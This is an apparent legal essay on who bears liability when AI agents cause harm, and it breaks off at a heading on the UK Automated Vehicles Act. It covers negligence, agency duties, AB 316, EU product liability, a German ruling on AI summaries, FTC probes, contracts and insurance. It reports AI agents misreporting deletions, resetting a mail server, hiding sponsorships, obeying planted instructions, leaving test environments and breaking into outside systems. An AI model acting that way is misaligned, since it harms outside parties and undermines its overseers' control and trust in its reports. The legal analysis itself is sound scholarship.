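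The tribunal member who decided the Air Canada chatbot case did not need a worker test, because he found the airline liable for its own carelessness. He never asked who controlled the chatbot's methods, or whether answering questions was part of the airline's usual business. Calling the chatbot an employee would not have helped Air Canada, since employers are ordinarily liable when their staff carelessly give customers wrong information.

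But the decision is weak authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem "only rather superficially". An employee represented the airline, which gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Rivers had no tests or monitoring records to assess, so he inferred carelessness largely from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. A company that kept good records might defend itself more successfully.

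The refund customer's position is also different, because the payment network relied on the fraud report and she did not. Her claim would look much like Moffatt's if the refund agent had wrongly told her she could keep a faulty product and still get her money back. She might have a better claim for defamation, which covers false statements to other people that damage someone's reputation. Many states protect a business that reports suspected wrongdoing to someone with a legitimate interest in it, unless the business knew the report was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Nobody at the retailer knew the report was false, because nobody had read it.

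### Measuring conduct without a state of mind

Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, so people who use software that has no intentions could escape liability. They would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a person to have acted knowingly or recklessly, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the software acted reasonably.

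Their reason is that the law often protects human freedom by requiring proof of knowledge or intent. A newspaper that had to pay for every honest mistake about a politician might stop publishing useful criticism. Software has no such freedom and will not censor itself out of fear. Ayres and Balkin also argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. If the job requires the highest standard of care, as a trustee's does, the company using the software must meet that standard.

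This would help the refund customer with the question of knowledge, but it leaves open whose conduct a court should measure. Ayres and Balkin sometimes write about holding the AI agent to an objective standard, and explain that this means holding the people behind it to reasonable care. The two standards can give different results, because a careful clerk might never have sent the report even if the retailer had tested and supervised the agent well. In discussing defamation, they compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, so the designer is liable only if it was negligent in designing or training the model. They also expect users to take reasonable steps to check accusations before passing them on, at least until models are reliable enough to trust.

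The careful clerk is the better standard if the aim is to avoid lowering the duty of care. Suppose the retailer's clerks carelessly reported five honest customers a month and the AI agent reports only one. A court might well find that the retailer acted reasonably in switching to the agent. But an employer has to pay for each clerk's careless mistake, however good its clerks are on average. If the retailer's good average were a defense, the customer whom the agent reported would be worse off than those whom the clerks reported.

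The comparison only works for jobs that people also do in much the same way. Cheong and colleagues argue that there is no professional baseline for AI agents themselves. Courts can judge a surgeon or a broker against licensing rules, professional codes and earlier malpractice cases, but benchmarks for AI agents rank models without defining acceptable conduct. This is a serious problem for an AI agent that scans millions of payments a second, but a smaller one for an agent that has taken over a refund clerk's job.

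### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao proposes a standard of care for developers that avoids judging the AI agent's decisions at all. It has four requirements:

- **Constraint verification gates:** Before a high-risk step, the AI agent describes what it plans to do and waits for confirmation. Every fraud report would need this, because it affects an outsider.
- **Epistemic transparency:** When someone may rely on the AI agent's advice, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is. The refund agent would distinguish a delivery that the carrier confirmed from one it had inferred.
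- **Runtime grounding:** The AI agent regularly checks that its work still serves the user's goal. A report sent after the case is closed should prompt such a check.
- **Forensic logging:** The developer or deployer keeps records of prompts, permissions, approvals and actions in a form that reveals tampering.

Yao notes that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before certain technical steps. The proposal would have them also ask before steps that matter legally, such as making a large payment or publishing an accusation. A user who knowingly turns off the approval requests would bear more of the blame, but the developer would still be at fault if the product could then invent accusations and send them to other people.

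The main advantage is that a court can check for these features in the code, the logs and the user interface without deciding whether a model reasoned well. But the standard therefore measures the product, not what the AI agent did to a particular person. A product could meet all four requirements and still send a false report because a tired employee clicked "approve". Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests, and that nobody has yet tested whether the standard works as intended. The person confirming the report also works for the retailer, while the customer suffers if it is wrong.

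### Harm that happens despite reasonable care

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises a more basic objection. He questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. English law has the same difficulty. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that someone without a contract to rely on generally has to show that another legal person owed them a duty of care and failed to act with reasonable care.

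Negligence law has never covered every accident. Careful drivers sometimes hit people, and the injured person may get nothing. This is a fair reason to leave a customer uncompensated if the refund agent makes a mistake that a careful clerk could also have made. It is less convincing if any careful clerk would have noticed the mistake, since the customer then bears a loss that a clerk's employer would have had to cover.

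Better procedures make this less common but cannot close the gap, and a retailer with excellent procedures is the hardest to sue. The law could close it by treating the deployer as an employer, as Lior and Diamantis propose, or by extending liability for defective products, which does not always require proof of carelessness. Yao accepts that strict liability, insurance or a compensation fund may work better when the responsible company cannot pay.

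### What an AI agent would owe its hirer

A human legal agent in turn owes the hirer duties of loyalty, obedience, disclosure and care, under §§ 8.01 to 8.12 of the newer agency Restatement. A purchasing manager, for example, must not take a secret commission from a supplier or exceed the budget. The manager must also tell the hirer important news about the supplier and do the job as competently as other purchasing managers would.

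Obedience requires some judgment, because instructions are rarely complete. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier, although the post office would have charged $75. The boss never mentioned a price, but the assistant probably had authority to spend the money, because a reasonable person would have understood the urgency the same way.

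Desai and Riedl would use these duties as a specification for engineers. Computer scientists already work on getting software to follow instructions, but Desai and Riedl find that these researchers have largely neglected conflicts of interest. Desai and Riedl want value alignment, which means designing and training software to act in line with people's goals, to include loyalty. The law of human agents would guide this "only by analogy".

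*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that loyalty needs separate attention because the company running an AI agent may be able to steer it toward the company's interests and against the user's. Suppose the payment network secretly paid the refund vendor a dollar for every fraud report. The vendor would have a reason to make the agent report fraud more readily, and the retailer would lose good customers without knowing why.

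Cheong and colleagues reply that AI agents cannot fulfill any of the four duties. Their evidence on loyalty includes a 2026 study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and did not tell users about the sponsorship. On disclosure, they describe an AI agent that assured a researcher it had deleted some names, when it had removed them from one file but still had them in its working context. Another AI agent, asked to delete a single email, reset the whole mail server. An AI agent also breaches the duty of obedience when it follows instructions that a stranger has planted.

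These are good reasons not to trust a product just because its maker calls it loyal. They count less against Desai and Riedl, who never claim that software can owe a duty. Cheong and colleagues also conclude that the standard for judging a human agent becomes a specification that someone has to build in beforehand. The two papers differ more on how well this is likely to work. Desai and Riedl are fairly optimistic about software controls and better alignment, while Cheong and colleagues emphasize how often current safeguards fail.

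Complete loyalty would be undesirable anyway. A perfectly obedient refund agent would report honest customers whenever the retailer told it to. Human legal agents don't have to follow unlawful instructions, and O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should similarly be designed to be loyal to the people they work for only within the bounds of the law.

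The remedies also differ. A purchasing manager who takes a secret commission can lose the job and may have to hand over the money. The refund agent has no money to hand over, so a breach of its specification gives the retailer no claim against it. To recover anything, the retailer needs a company that owes it the duty. If the vendor is the retailer's legal agent, it must not profit secretly from the work, and the retailer could claim the payment network's dollars from it.

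## Checking what statutes, regulators, contracts and insurance already settle

A lawyer for the refund customer would probably turn to the worker tests only for questions that statutes, regulators and contracts leave unsettled. Some statutes already rule out arguments that a company might make about its AI agent, or name the company that must pay for certain harms. Regulators have powers of their own, and the contract between the retailer and the vendor usually determines which of them ultimately bears a loss.

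### California's bar on blaming the AI

If the customer sued in California, the retailer could not defend itself by arguing that nobody there chose to report her and that the AI agent acted on its own. Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The rule covers the lab, the vendor, the retailer and the florist with the bookkeeping product.

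Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It removes a defense without creating a new claim, so the customer must still prove an existing legal wrong, such as negligence. Defendants keep their other defenses under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, including the right to present evidence about causation and foreseeability and to show that someone else was at fault.

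The retailer could use all of these. On causation, it might show that the payment network had already blocked the customer because of a report from another store. On foreseeability, it might show that nothing in its tests or in published incidents suggested the agent would misread a delivery record. It could also blame the vendor for changing the model overnight without warning. If a jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to the vendor and 25 percent to the retailer, the customer could generally still collect the whole $40,000 from either company. The two companies would then divide it, with the vendor bearing $30,000 and the retailer $10,000.

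A retailer can argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, but not that the agent did it alone. The difference is small, and lawyers will try to pass off the second argument as the first. The California Legislature (2025) explained in its analysis of the bill that amendments made that September were meant to clarify which defenses and evidence remained. Judges will still have to separate the two arguments case by case.

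AB 316 may also conflict with Yao's idea of a computational frolic, in which a user is not liable if an AI agent drops its assigned goal. A user who argued this in California would come close to raising the defense that AB 316 bars, that the AI acted autonomously. But a victim who relies on vicarious liability must prove that the act fell within the scope of the job, so the user could argue that they were only disputing the victim's case, not raising a defense. The statute does not resolve whether the user could make this argument.

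### Laws against AI personhood

Several states have passed laws that prevent an AI agent from being the defendant itself. Idaho's 2022 law bars granting personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to recognize AI, plants or bodies of water, among other things, as legal persons. These laws mostly confirm what courts would have held anyway, and they do not specify who must pay instead.

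Bills introduced in Missouri and Ohio in 2025 would make the owner or user who put the AI to work responsible for the harm it causes, and would make the developer liable only if a product defect caused the harm. In the refund example, the retailer would be the obvious defendant, and the customer would not need to compare the agent with a clerk. The florist would also be the obvious defendant, so a rule that names the user is easy to apply but hard on small businesses that buy finished products.

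The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed the same question in a January 2026 draft statement on liability for AI harms. In its view, AI has no legal personality in English law, so it cannot be liable, and nobody can be vicariously liable for it. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

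That last point also applies in the United States. If a clerk at the retailer approves 200 fraud reports in an hour without reading them, the clerk is a human employee who has done the job badly. The retailer answers for the clerk as it would for any other employee, so the customer doesn't need an analogy between AI agents and employees.

### The European Union's product liability rules

A victim who sues over a defective product does not have to find an employer or prove carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new directive settles this by covering stand-alone software, software as a service and AI systems, according to Pliauskaite (2024) in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*. It excludes free and open-source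 software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, so older products stay under the old rules.

Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that, under the preamble, the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer. In the refund example, the vendor is the manufacturer of the AI agent, and the lab is the manufacturer of a component, the model. The lab is also liable if the model was defective and caused the harm. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative.

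The retailer is not liable under the directive merely for using the agent. It would count as a manufacturer if it built the agent from a published model for its own use, which the definition expressly includes, or if it substantially modified the vendor's product without the vendor's involvement. Filling in the instructions that the product asks for would probably not count as substantial modification. The directive can therefore make the lab liable but mostly not the retailer, whereas the worker tests tend to do the reverse.

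However, a person can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. Property used only for work and data used for professional purposes are excluded, and companies cannot claim. Financial loss on its own, discrimination and breach of privacy do not give rise to liability.

The refund customer could not recover her $40,000 under the directive, unless perhaps the accusation had made her ill and the illness caused the loss. The florist's bride could not claim for her lost mortgage offer either. PocketOS could not claim because it is a company, and its database would be excluded anyway because it was for business. The directive would fit well if the vendor's software had made a delivery robot hit someone and injure their leg. But much of the office work AI agents do is moving money, answering customers and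 keeping records, and most of the harm from doing this badly is financial.

For damage that does count, the claimant has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and a court can take into account its ability to go on learning after its release. Several rules make the proof easier:

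- Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect.
- A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
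- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. As with the ABC test, the company holding the evidence has to do more of the explaining.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people who sue under national fault rules by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Someone in the refund customer's position must therefore rely on national law, which varies a lot. French courts readily compensate financial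 harm caused by carelessness, while German courts generally do so only if the victim can point to a particular protected interest or a statute meant to protect people like them.

### The German ruling on Google's summaries

German law protects people and businesses against false statements, and a Munich court has applied that protection to AI. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the AI summaries above Google's search results had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. On May 28, 2026, the court granted an interim injunction against Google.

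German law usually treats a search engine as an indirect participant, liable for other people's pages only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The court held that Google's summaries are different because its system combines the sources into a new text with claims that none of them contains. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so the court treated the statements as Google's own. Earlier judges had spared search engines broad duties to check content because nobody could use the internet without them, but users can manage without the summaries.

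Google argued that users could check the answers. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected this argument, much as the tribunal had rejected Air Canada's argument that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its website. Google told reporters that the overwhelming majority of its summaries are accurate. Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal and that the ruling is not yet final.

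Vetrugno reads three other German cases, from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, as supporting the same conclusion under different statutes, and concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public "owns what that system says". An interim order is weak support for such a broad rule, and the Federal Court of Justice has yet to rule on the appeal from Hamm. An injunction also stops a statement without compensating anyone it harmed. German courts can grant one without finding fault, which a claim for damages usually requires.

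Google was also the lab, the vendor and the deployer, so the Munich judges did not have to choose among them. In the refund example, the retailer introduced the system and the vendor controls the software. The retailer seems the better candidate to answer for the report, because it went out in the retailer's name and the payment network read it as the retailer's accusation. Even without damages, an order to withdraw the report would help the customer by stopping their losses from growing.

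### The Federal Trade Commission's position

American regulators have reached a similar view through consumer protection law. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who told a Reuters event on September 25, 2026 that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson objected to describing AI agents in human terms because he thinks companies use that language to avoid responsibility. He also thinks existing law should be tried before Congress writes more.

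This is close to the Restatement's view that a program is an instrument of its user. It fits the version of the refund example in which the retailer told the agent to report anyone who asked for three refunds. It fits the forbidden report less well, because there the tool did what its user had told it not to do. A company can still be responsible when its tool fails in a way the company should have guarded against, but that requires an argument about whether the company took enough care, which Ferguson's comparison does not provide.

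His position has become tougher. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, and the agency dropped that order after he became chairman. The two positions may be consistent, because Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, whereas in the incidents of summer 2026 the labs were running the AI agents themselves.

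Zweifel-Keegan reports that by the end of September the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigation covers agent safety controls, customer data and incidents in which AI agents left their test environments. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* described plans to seek testimony from executives. On October 15, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

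The FTC can show that a practice was unfair without classifying anyone as an employee. It must prove that the practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A retailer whose agent wrongly reported dozens of customers a month could well meet that test. But only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act, so the refund customer could not sue under it, and an order requiring the retailer to improve its controls would not repay her. Some state consumer laws do let individuals sue.

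### Hacking laws that require intent

Criminal law is a worse fit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified on September 30 at a Senate subcommittee hearing about AI agents that hack. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Ohm thought the result would read like an indictment with a confession in it.

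The replacement fails legally because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the models to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the statute as it stands.

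Vicarious liability does not readily solve this. American companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit for them, but in those cases an employee has the guilty mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a trading agent that wrongly concludes that spoofing (placing orders one plans to cancel, to mislead other traders) is legal, and does it. The people involved were at most negligent, which is not enough for this crime, and according to the article it is doubtful that courts could constitutionally use vicarious liability to supply the missing guilty mind.

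Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, argued to Johnson that only the first company could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents a repeat is at least knowing. Several incidents had already occurred. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered the live systems of three organizations during security evaluations. However, a lab can know that its models sometimes break out without knowing that they will enter a particular company's servers on a particular day. Kajunju's description is closer to recklessness, and most hacking offenses require a more culpable state of mind.

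Civil claims are easier. Ohm testified that the FTC's powers and state injury law could both be used to hold AI companies accountable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). An advocacy group has already sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). It is seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

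Ohm would prefer a clearer statute. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) lists his proposals, which include letting people sue developers and deployers for losses from an AI agent's cyberattack, and strict liability for the resulting deaths and serious injuries. Roll Call describes a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy as making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, says a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and lacked reasonable safeguards against it. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, so the bill would deal with the missing intent by no longer requiring it. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according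 to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The refund customer can mostly ignore the problem of intent, because a negligence claim doesn't require it. But intent could matter if she sued for defamation, because many states protect honest reports of suspected wrongdoing.

### What vendors' contracts usually promise

The contract between the retailer and the vendor may matter more to them than any of these laws. Its most important clauses are indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's losses from certain claims, and caps, which limit how much one company can owe the other.

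The standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025 limit each lab's total liability, with some exceptions, to about what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Each lab also promises to defend business customers against claims that its service infringes someone's intellectual property. Neither makes a similar promise for claims by a stranger who loses money because the model got a fact wrong. The customer has to protect the lab against some claims that arise from how the customer uses the service.

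In the refund example, the lab's customer is the vendor. Under terms like these, the vendor could not expect the lab to cover a false fraud report, even if the model's reasoning caused it. What the retailer can recover from the vendor depends on their own agreement, and a large chain can negotiate much better terms than a florist who accepts the vendor's standard ones.

None of these terms bind the refund customer, as the *Mersey Docks* case illustrates. If the vendor carelessly caused her loss, it owes her the full amount, whatever limit it has agreed with the retailer. The EU directive explicitly bars manufacturers of defective products from using a contract to limit or exclude what they owe an injured person. An indemnity does not change whom she can sue either, and if the vendor has gone bankrupt, its promise to indemnify the retailer may be worthless.

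### Insurance exclusions

Businesses commonly buy general liability insurance, which covers injuries, damaged property and a category called "personal and advertising injury" that includes libel. The refund customer's financial loss is neither an injury nor property damage, so the policy would be most likely to cover a defamation claim against the retailer.

Optional exclusions for generative AI may close that route. Verisk, a company whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced them in January 2026. One removes coverage for all three kinds of harm if they arise out of generative AI, and another removes it only for personal and advertising injury. The forms define generative AI broadly enough to include a model that writes text, as the refund agent does when it writes its reports. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion, for professional and directors' liability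 policies, that applies to almost any use of AI.

An insurer can choose whether to add such an exclusion, and some companies sell insurance specifically for AI losses. In 2025, Armilla began offering insurance against losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. A vendor may also have a professional policy that covers customers' financial losses from faulty software. The retailer would have to read its own policy and ask for the vendor's to find out what is covered.

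An exclusion does not reduce what the retailer owes, but it can leave the customer uncompensated, because a small business without insurance may never pay the judgment. It also weakens the traditional argument for holding employers liable, which is that they can insure against their workers' wrongs. If insurers decline to cover AI agents, the retailer bears the risk alone until a better insurance market develops.

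### Who finally pays the $40,000

Suppose the vendor has promised to cover outsiders' claims that result from errors in its software, but not those that result from the retailer's instructions. The contract caps the vendor's total liability to the retailer each year at that year's fees, which come to $60,000 at $5,000 a month. The retailer's insurance excludes AI. The table shows how much of the loss the vendor and the retailer each bear in the end, leaving aside legal costs.

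| What happened | Customer | Retailer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer is liable, and the software misread a delivery record | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| The same, but the vendor has already paid the retailer $35,000 for other claims that year | $0 | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| The same as the first case, but the vendor is bankrupt and pays nothing | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
| The retailer is liable because it told the agent to report anyone with three refunds | $0 | $40,000 | $0 |
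| The customer sues the vendor directly and proves that only the vendor was careless | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |
| The software made an error, but nobody was careless and the court rejects the comparison with an employer | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

The cap makes no difference to a single claim of this size, but it matters if the mistake is repeated. If the agent wrongly reported one customer every two months and the retailer was liable for $40,000 each time, the year's losses would be $240,000. The vendor would cover $60,000, leaving the retailer to pay $180,000, the same amount it saves in a year by not employing clerks. A retailer that expects such errors should negotiate a higher cap on outsiders' claims or pay clerks to check the reports.

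In the last case, the customer gets nothing under the contract, because the vendor promised to cover only what the retailer owes, and the retailer owes nothing. AB 316 does not help her either, since the retailer wins without blaming the software, and the EU directive excludes her kind of loss. If the court treated the retailer as the agent's employer and found that a careful clerk would not have sent the report, the retailer would owe her $40,000 and could recover all of it from the vendor.

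## Choosing how much autonomy to give an AI agent

How closely a retailer supervises its AI agent depends partly on who pays for the agent's mistakes. If supervising the agent makes a company liable, the company has a reason to let it run unsupervised, even when an inexpensive check would prevent serious harm. Economists described this problem with human workers long before anyone used AI agents.

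### Avoiding liability by giving up control

In *Beyond Master-Servant*, Arlen and MacLeod (2005) argue that vicarious liability gives companies bad incentives because it covers employees but not contractors. A company may avoid controlling a worker directly even when doing so would be an efficient way to prevent accidents. It also has a reason to hire contractors who are too poor to pay a judgment, presumably because such contractors can leave the cost of accidents out of their prices.

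The control test removes part of this incentive, because a right to control the work counts even if the hirer never uses it. A retailer that could require approval for fraud reports should gain nothing by not requiring it. But it can give up the right altogether by buying a sealed product. It can also gain by not monitoring the agent if a court gives most weight to actual practice, as the new federal wage rule does, or to who chose the steps, as Yao does.

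Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, noticed the same weakness in the Restatement's list of factors, which starts with the control the hirer has "by the agreement". A hirer can escape liability by agreeing not to control the worker. Sykes would ask instead whether the hirer can influence how carefully the worker acts. In cases where a gas station customer slipped on grease or an attendant botched a repair, courts looked for signs that the oil company controlled the station, and some cited a contract clause about clean restrooms. Such a clause is weak evidence of whether the company could have prevented the accident.

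Sykes argues that the effect of making a hirer liable depends largely on whether the hirer can easily observe the worker's precautions. If it can, and the worker could not pay a judgment alone, making the hirer liable leads to the right amount of care. If it cannot, the hirer can only reward good outcomes and punish bad ones, and punishment has little effect on a worker whom a judgment would already bankrupt. Sykes still thinks making the hirer liable rarely does more harm than good.

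Rewards and penalties do not work on an AI agent, but its log can record each step, so a deployer can often observe the agent more easily than an employer can watch a driver. Sykes counts work as observable if a liable hirer would find it worth watching, whether or not the hirer does watch it. By that standard, an agent's work is equally observable whether a retailer reads the log every day or never opens it.

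### The cost of a review under different rules

Suppose a smaller retailer's AI agent sends 300 fraud reports a year. Without review, there is a 5 percent chance each year that one of them costs an honest customer $40,000. A clerk paid $20 an hour could spend six minutes checking each report, which would cost $600 a year and cut the chance to 1 percent.

Without review, the expected harm is 5 percent of $40,000, or $2,000 a year. With review, it falls to $400, and the clerk's $600 brings the total cost to $1,000. Review is therefore worthwhile because it prevents $1,600 of expected harm for $600. The table shows what the retailer would expect to pay each year under different rules, and how much of the harm customers would bear.

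| Rule | Retailer pays with review | Retailer pays without review | What it does | Customers bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it supervises | $1,000 | $0 | Skips review | $2,000 |
| Liable either way | $1,000 | $2,000 | Reviews | $0 |
| Liable only if it carelessly skipped review | $600 | $2,000 | Reviews | $400 |

The first rule is the worst for everyone except the retailer, which saves $1,000 by exposing its customers to five times the risk.

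The third rule, a negligence duty to review, again gives the retailer a reason to check the reports, but only if a court can find out whether it did. Suppose a retailer that skipped review would be caught only a quarter of the time because it kept no records. Its expected liability would fall from $2,000 to $500, less than the $600 cost of review. Review costs less than skipping it only if the chance of being caught is above 30 percent. A rule that lets courts infer from missing records that the retailer skipped review would help keep the chance above that level.

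A negligence duty also has less effect on whether the retailer uses the agent for this job at all. If fraud reports save the retailer $800 a year and review costs it $600, it gains $200 by continuing to send them. But customers still bear $400 of harm, so overall the reports cost $200 more than they save. A retailer that was liable for that harm with or without review would stop sending them.

### Companies that cannot pay

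These results assume that the company can pay $40,000. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes what happens when it can't. A company with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, since it can't lose more than it has. It therefore takes too little care and takes on too much risky work, as Shavell (2005) again concluded for people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause.

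Suppose a new vendor with only $10,000 is responsible for reviewing the reports and is the only company liable. Review would cut its chance of losing the $10,000 from 5 percent to 1 percent, which is worth $400 a year. Review costs $600, so the vendor skips it. Review would save the vendor money only if it had more than $15,000 to lose.

Shavell found that a negligence rule makes this problem less severe, because taking care frees a company from liability instead of only making liability less likely. In the example, reviewing would save the vendor $500 by removing the risk of losing its $10,000, but that is still less than the $600 cost of reviewing. The vendor would review only if it had more than $12,000, so the duty to review that works on a solvent retailer has no effect on this vendor. A contract that caps what a vendor owes its customers can similarly weaken a rich vendor's incentive.

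One remedy Shavell discusses is to extend liability to another company that has money and can influence the one taking the risk. If the retailer were also liable, it would have to cover at least $30,000 of each loss. Review would then save the retailer $1,200 a year, so it would be willing to pay the vendor $600 to do it. This is a good economic reason to make deployers answer for AI agents they buy from small vendors.

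Compulsory insurance is another remedy, but it works only if the insurer can tell how careful the vendor is. An insurer that could see the permission settings and review records might charge $400 a year with review and $2,000 without, and the vendor would choose review. If the insurer had to charge everyone the same price, an insured vendor would have no financial reason to review anything. A vendor's settings are probably easier to inspect than a driver's habits, although many insurers are currently more interested in excluding AI from coverage than in pricing its risks.

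A legislature could instead require a minimum amount of assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. A florist might easily pay $1,000 a year for the risks of an AI agent without having $40,000 in the bank.

### Sharing liability according to what each company knows

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses similar economics to work out how the companies behind an AI agent should share liability. Making a stranger bear a harm they could not have avoided would not prevent anything. Herbosch would therefore let the victim claim against both the deployer and the developer, a category that covers the lab and the vendor together.

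Herbosch thinks the developer of a highly complex product, such as an autonomous vehicle, should probably be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. A deployer would instead have a duty of care that increases with the information it has about the AI agent and its limits. Herbosch considers strict liability too inflexible for deployers, although their duty could come close to it in simple cases where they have all the relevant information. Developers would then have a reason to explain their products well, because a better-informed deployer would bear more of the loss.

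On this approach, the retailer would owe a lot of care, while the florist's vendor would bear more of the loss. Deployers might then avoid learning about their AI agents, just as they might avoid controlling them. Herbosch's standard mostly prevents this because it depends on the information the developer provided, so a deployer could not reduce its duty by not reading the manual.

Herbosch also argues that choosing an AI agent can be careless even if the agent does better than people. A doctor who uses an outdated diagnostic tool may be negligent if a better one is reasonably available, even if the old tool outperforms most doctors. A retailer that had cut false reports from five a month to one would still have to explain why it hadn't switched to an agent that made one a year.

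There is also an argument for less liability. When the refund agent catches a real fraudster, other stores benefit too, but they don't pay the retailer for it. If the retailer has to pay for all the harm, it may therefore switch off an agent that does more good than harm. Herbosch suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover part of the cost, which seems much fairer than leaving it with the customer the agent wrongly accused.

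### Scales of autonomy

A deployer also needs a way to describe how much autonomy an AI agent has. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels. They depend on how broad the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when to act and how to do the task, and what outside tools and websites the agent can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user keeps most of the liability. At level 5, the agent pursues open-ended goals with minimal human involvement, and the developer bears more of the liability.

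*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also has five levels, but names them after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the AI agent when needed, while an observer can only watch and stop it. This scale treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the software's capability, which is useful for a deployer because the same model can run at several levels. The retailer is an approver if the refund agent needs an employee's approval before sending a fraud report, and an observer if the agent can send it without approval.

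Both scales assign one level of autonomy to a whole AI agent, which is too coarse for the refund agent. It might reasonably look up orders unsupervised, pay small refunds subject to later checks, and need approval before accusing anyone of fraud.

A bigger problem with using the levels to allocate liability is that deployers often choose the level themselves. A retailer could turn off the approval step, moving its AI agent up to level 5, and then argue that the developer should pay. Interface warns that users might deploy very autonomous AI agents carelessly if they thought they were "off the hook", and recommends keeping some liability on both sides. It also hopes that heavier liability at level 5 would encourage developers to build products with approval steps and other controls.

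### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

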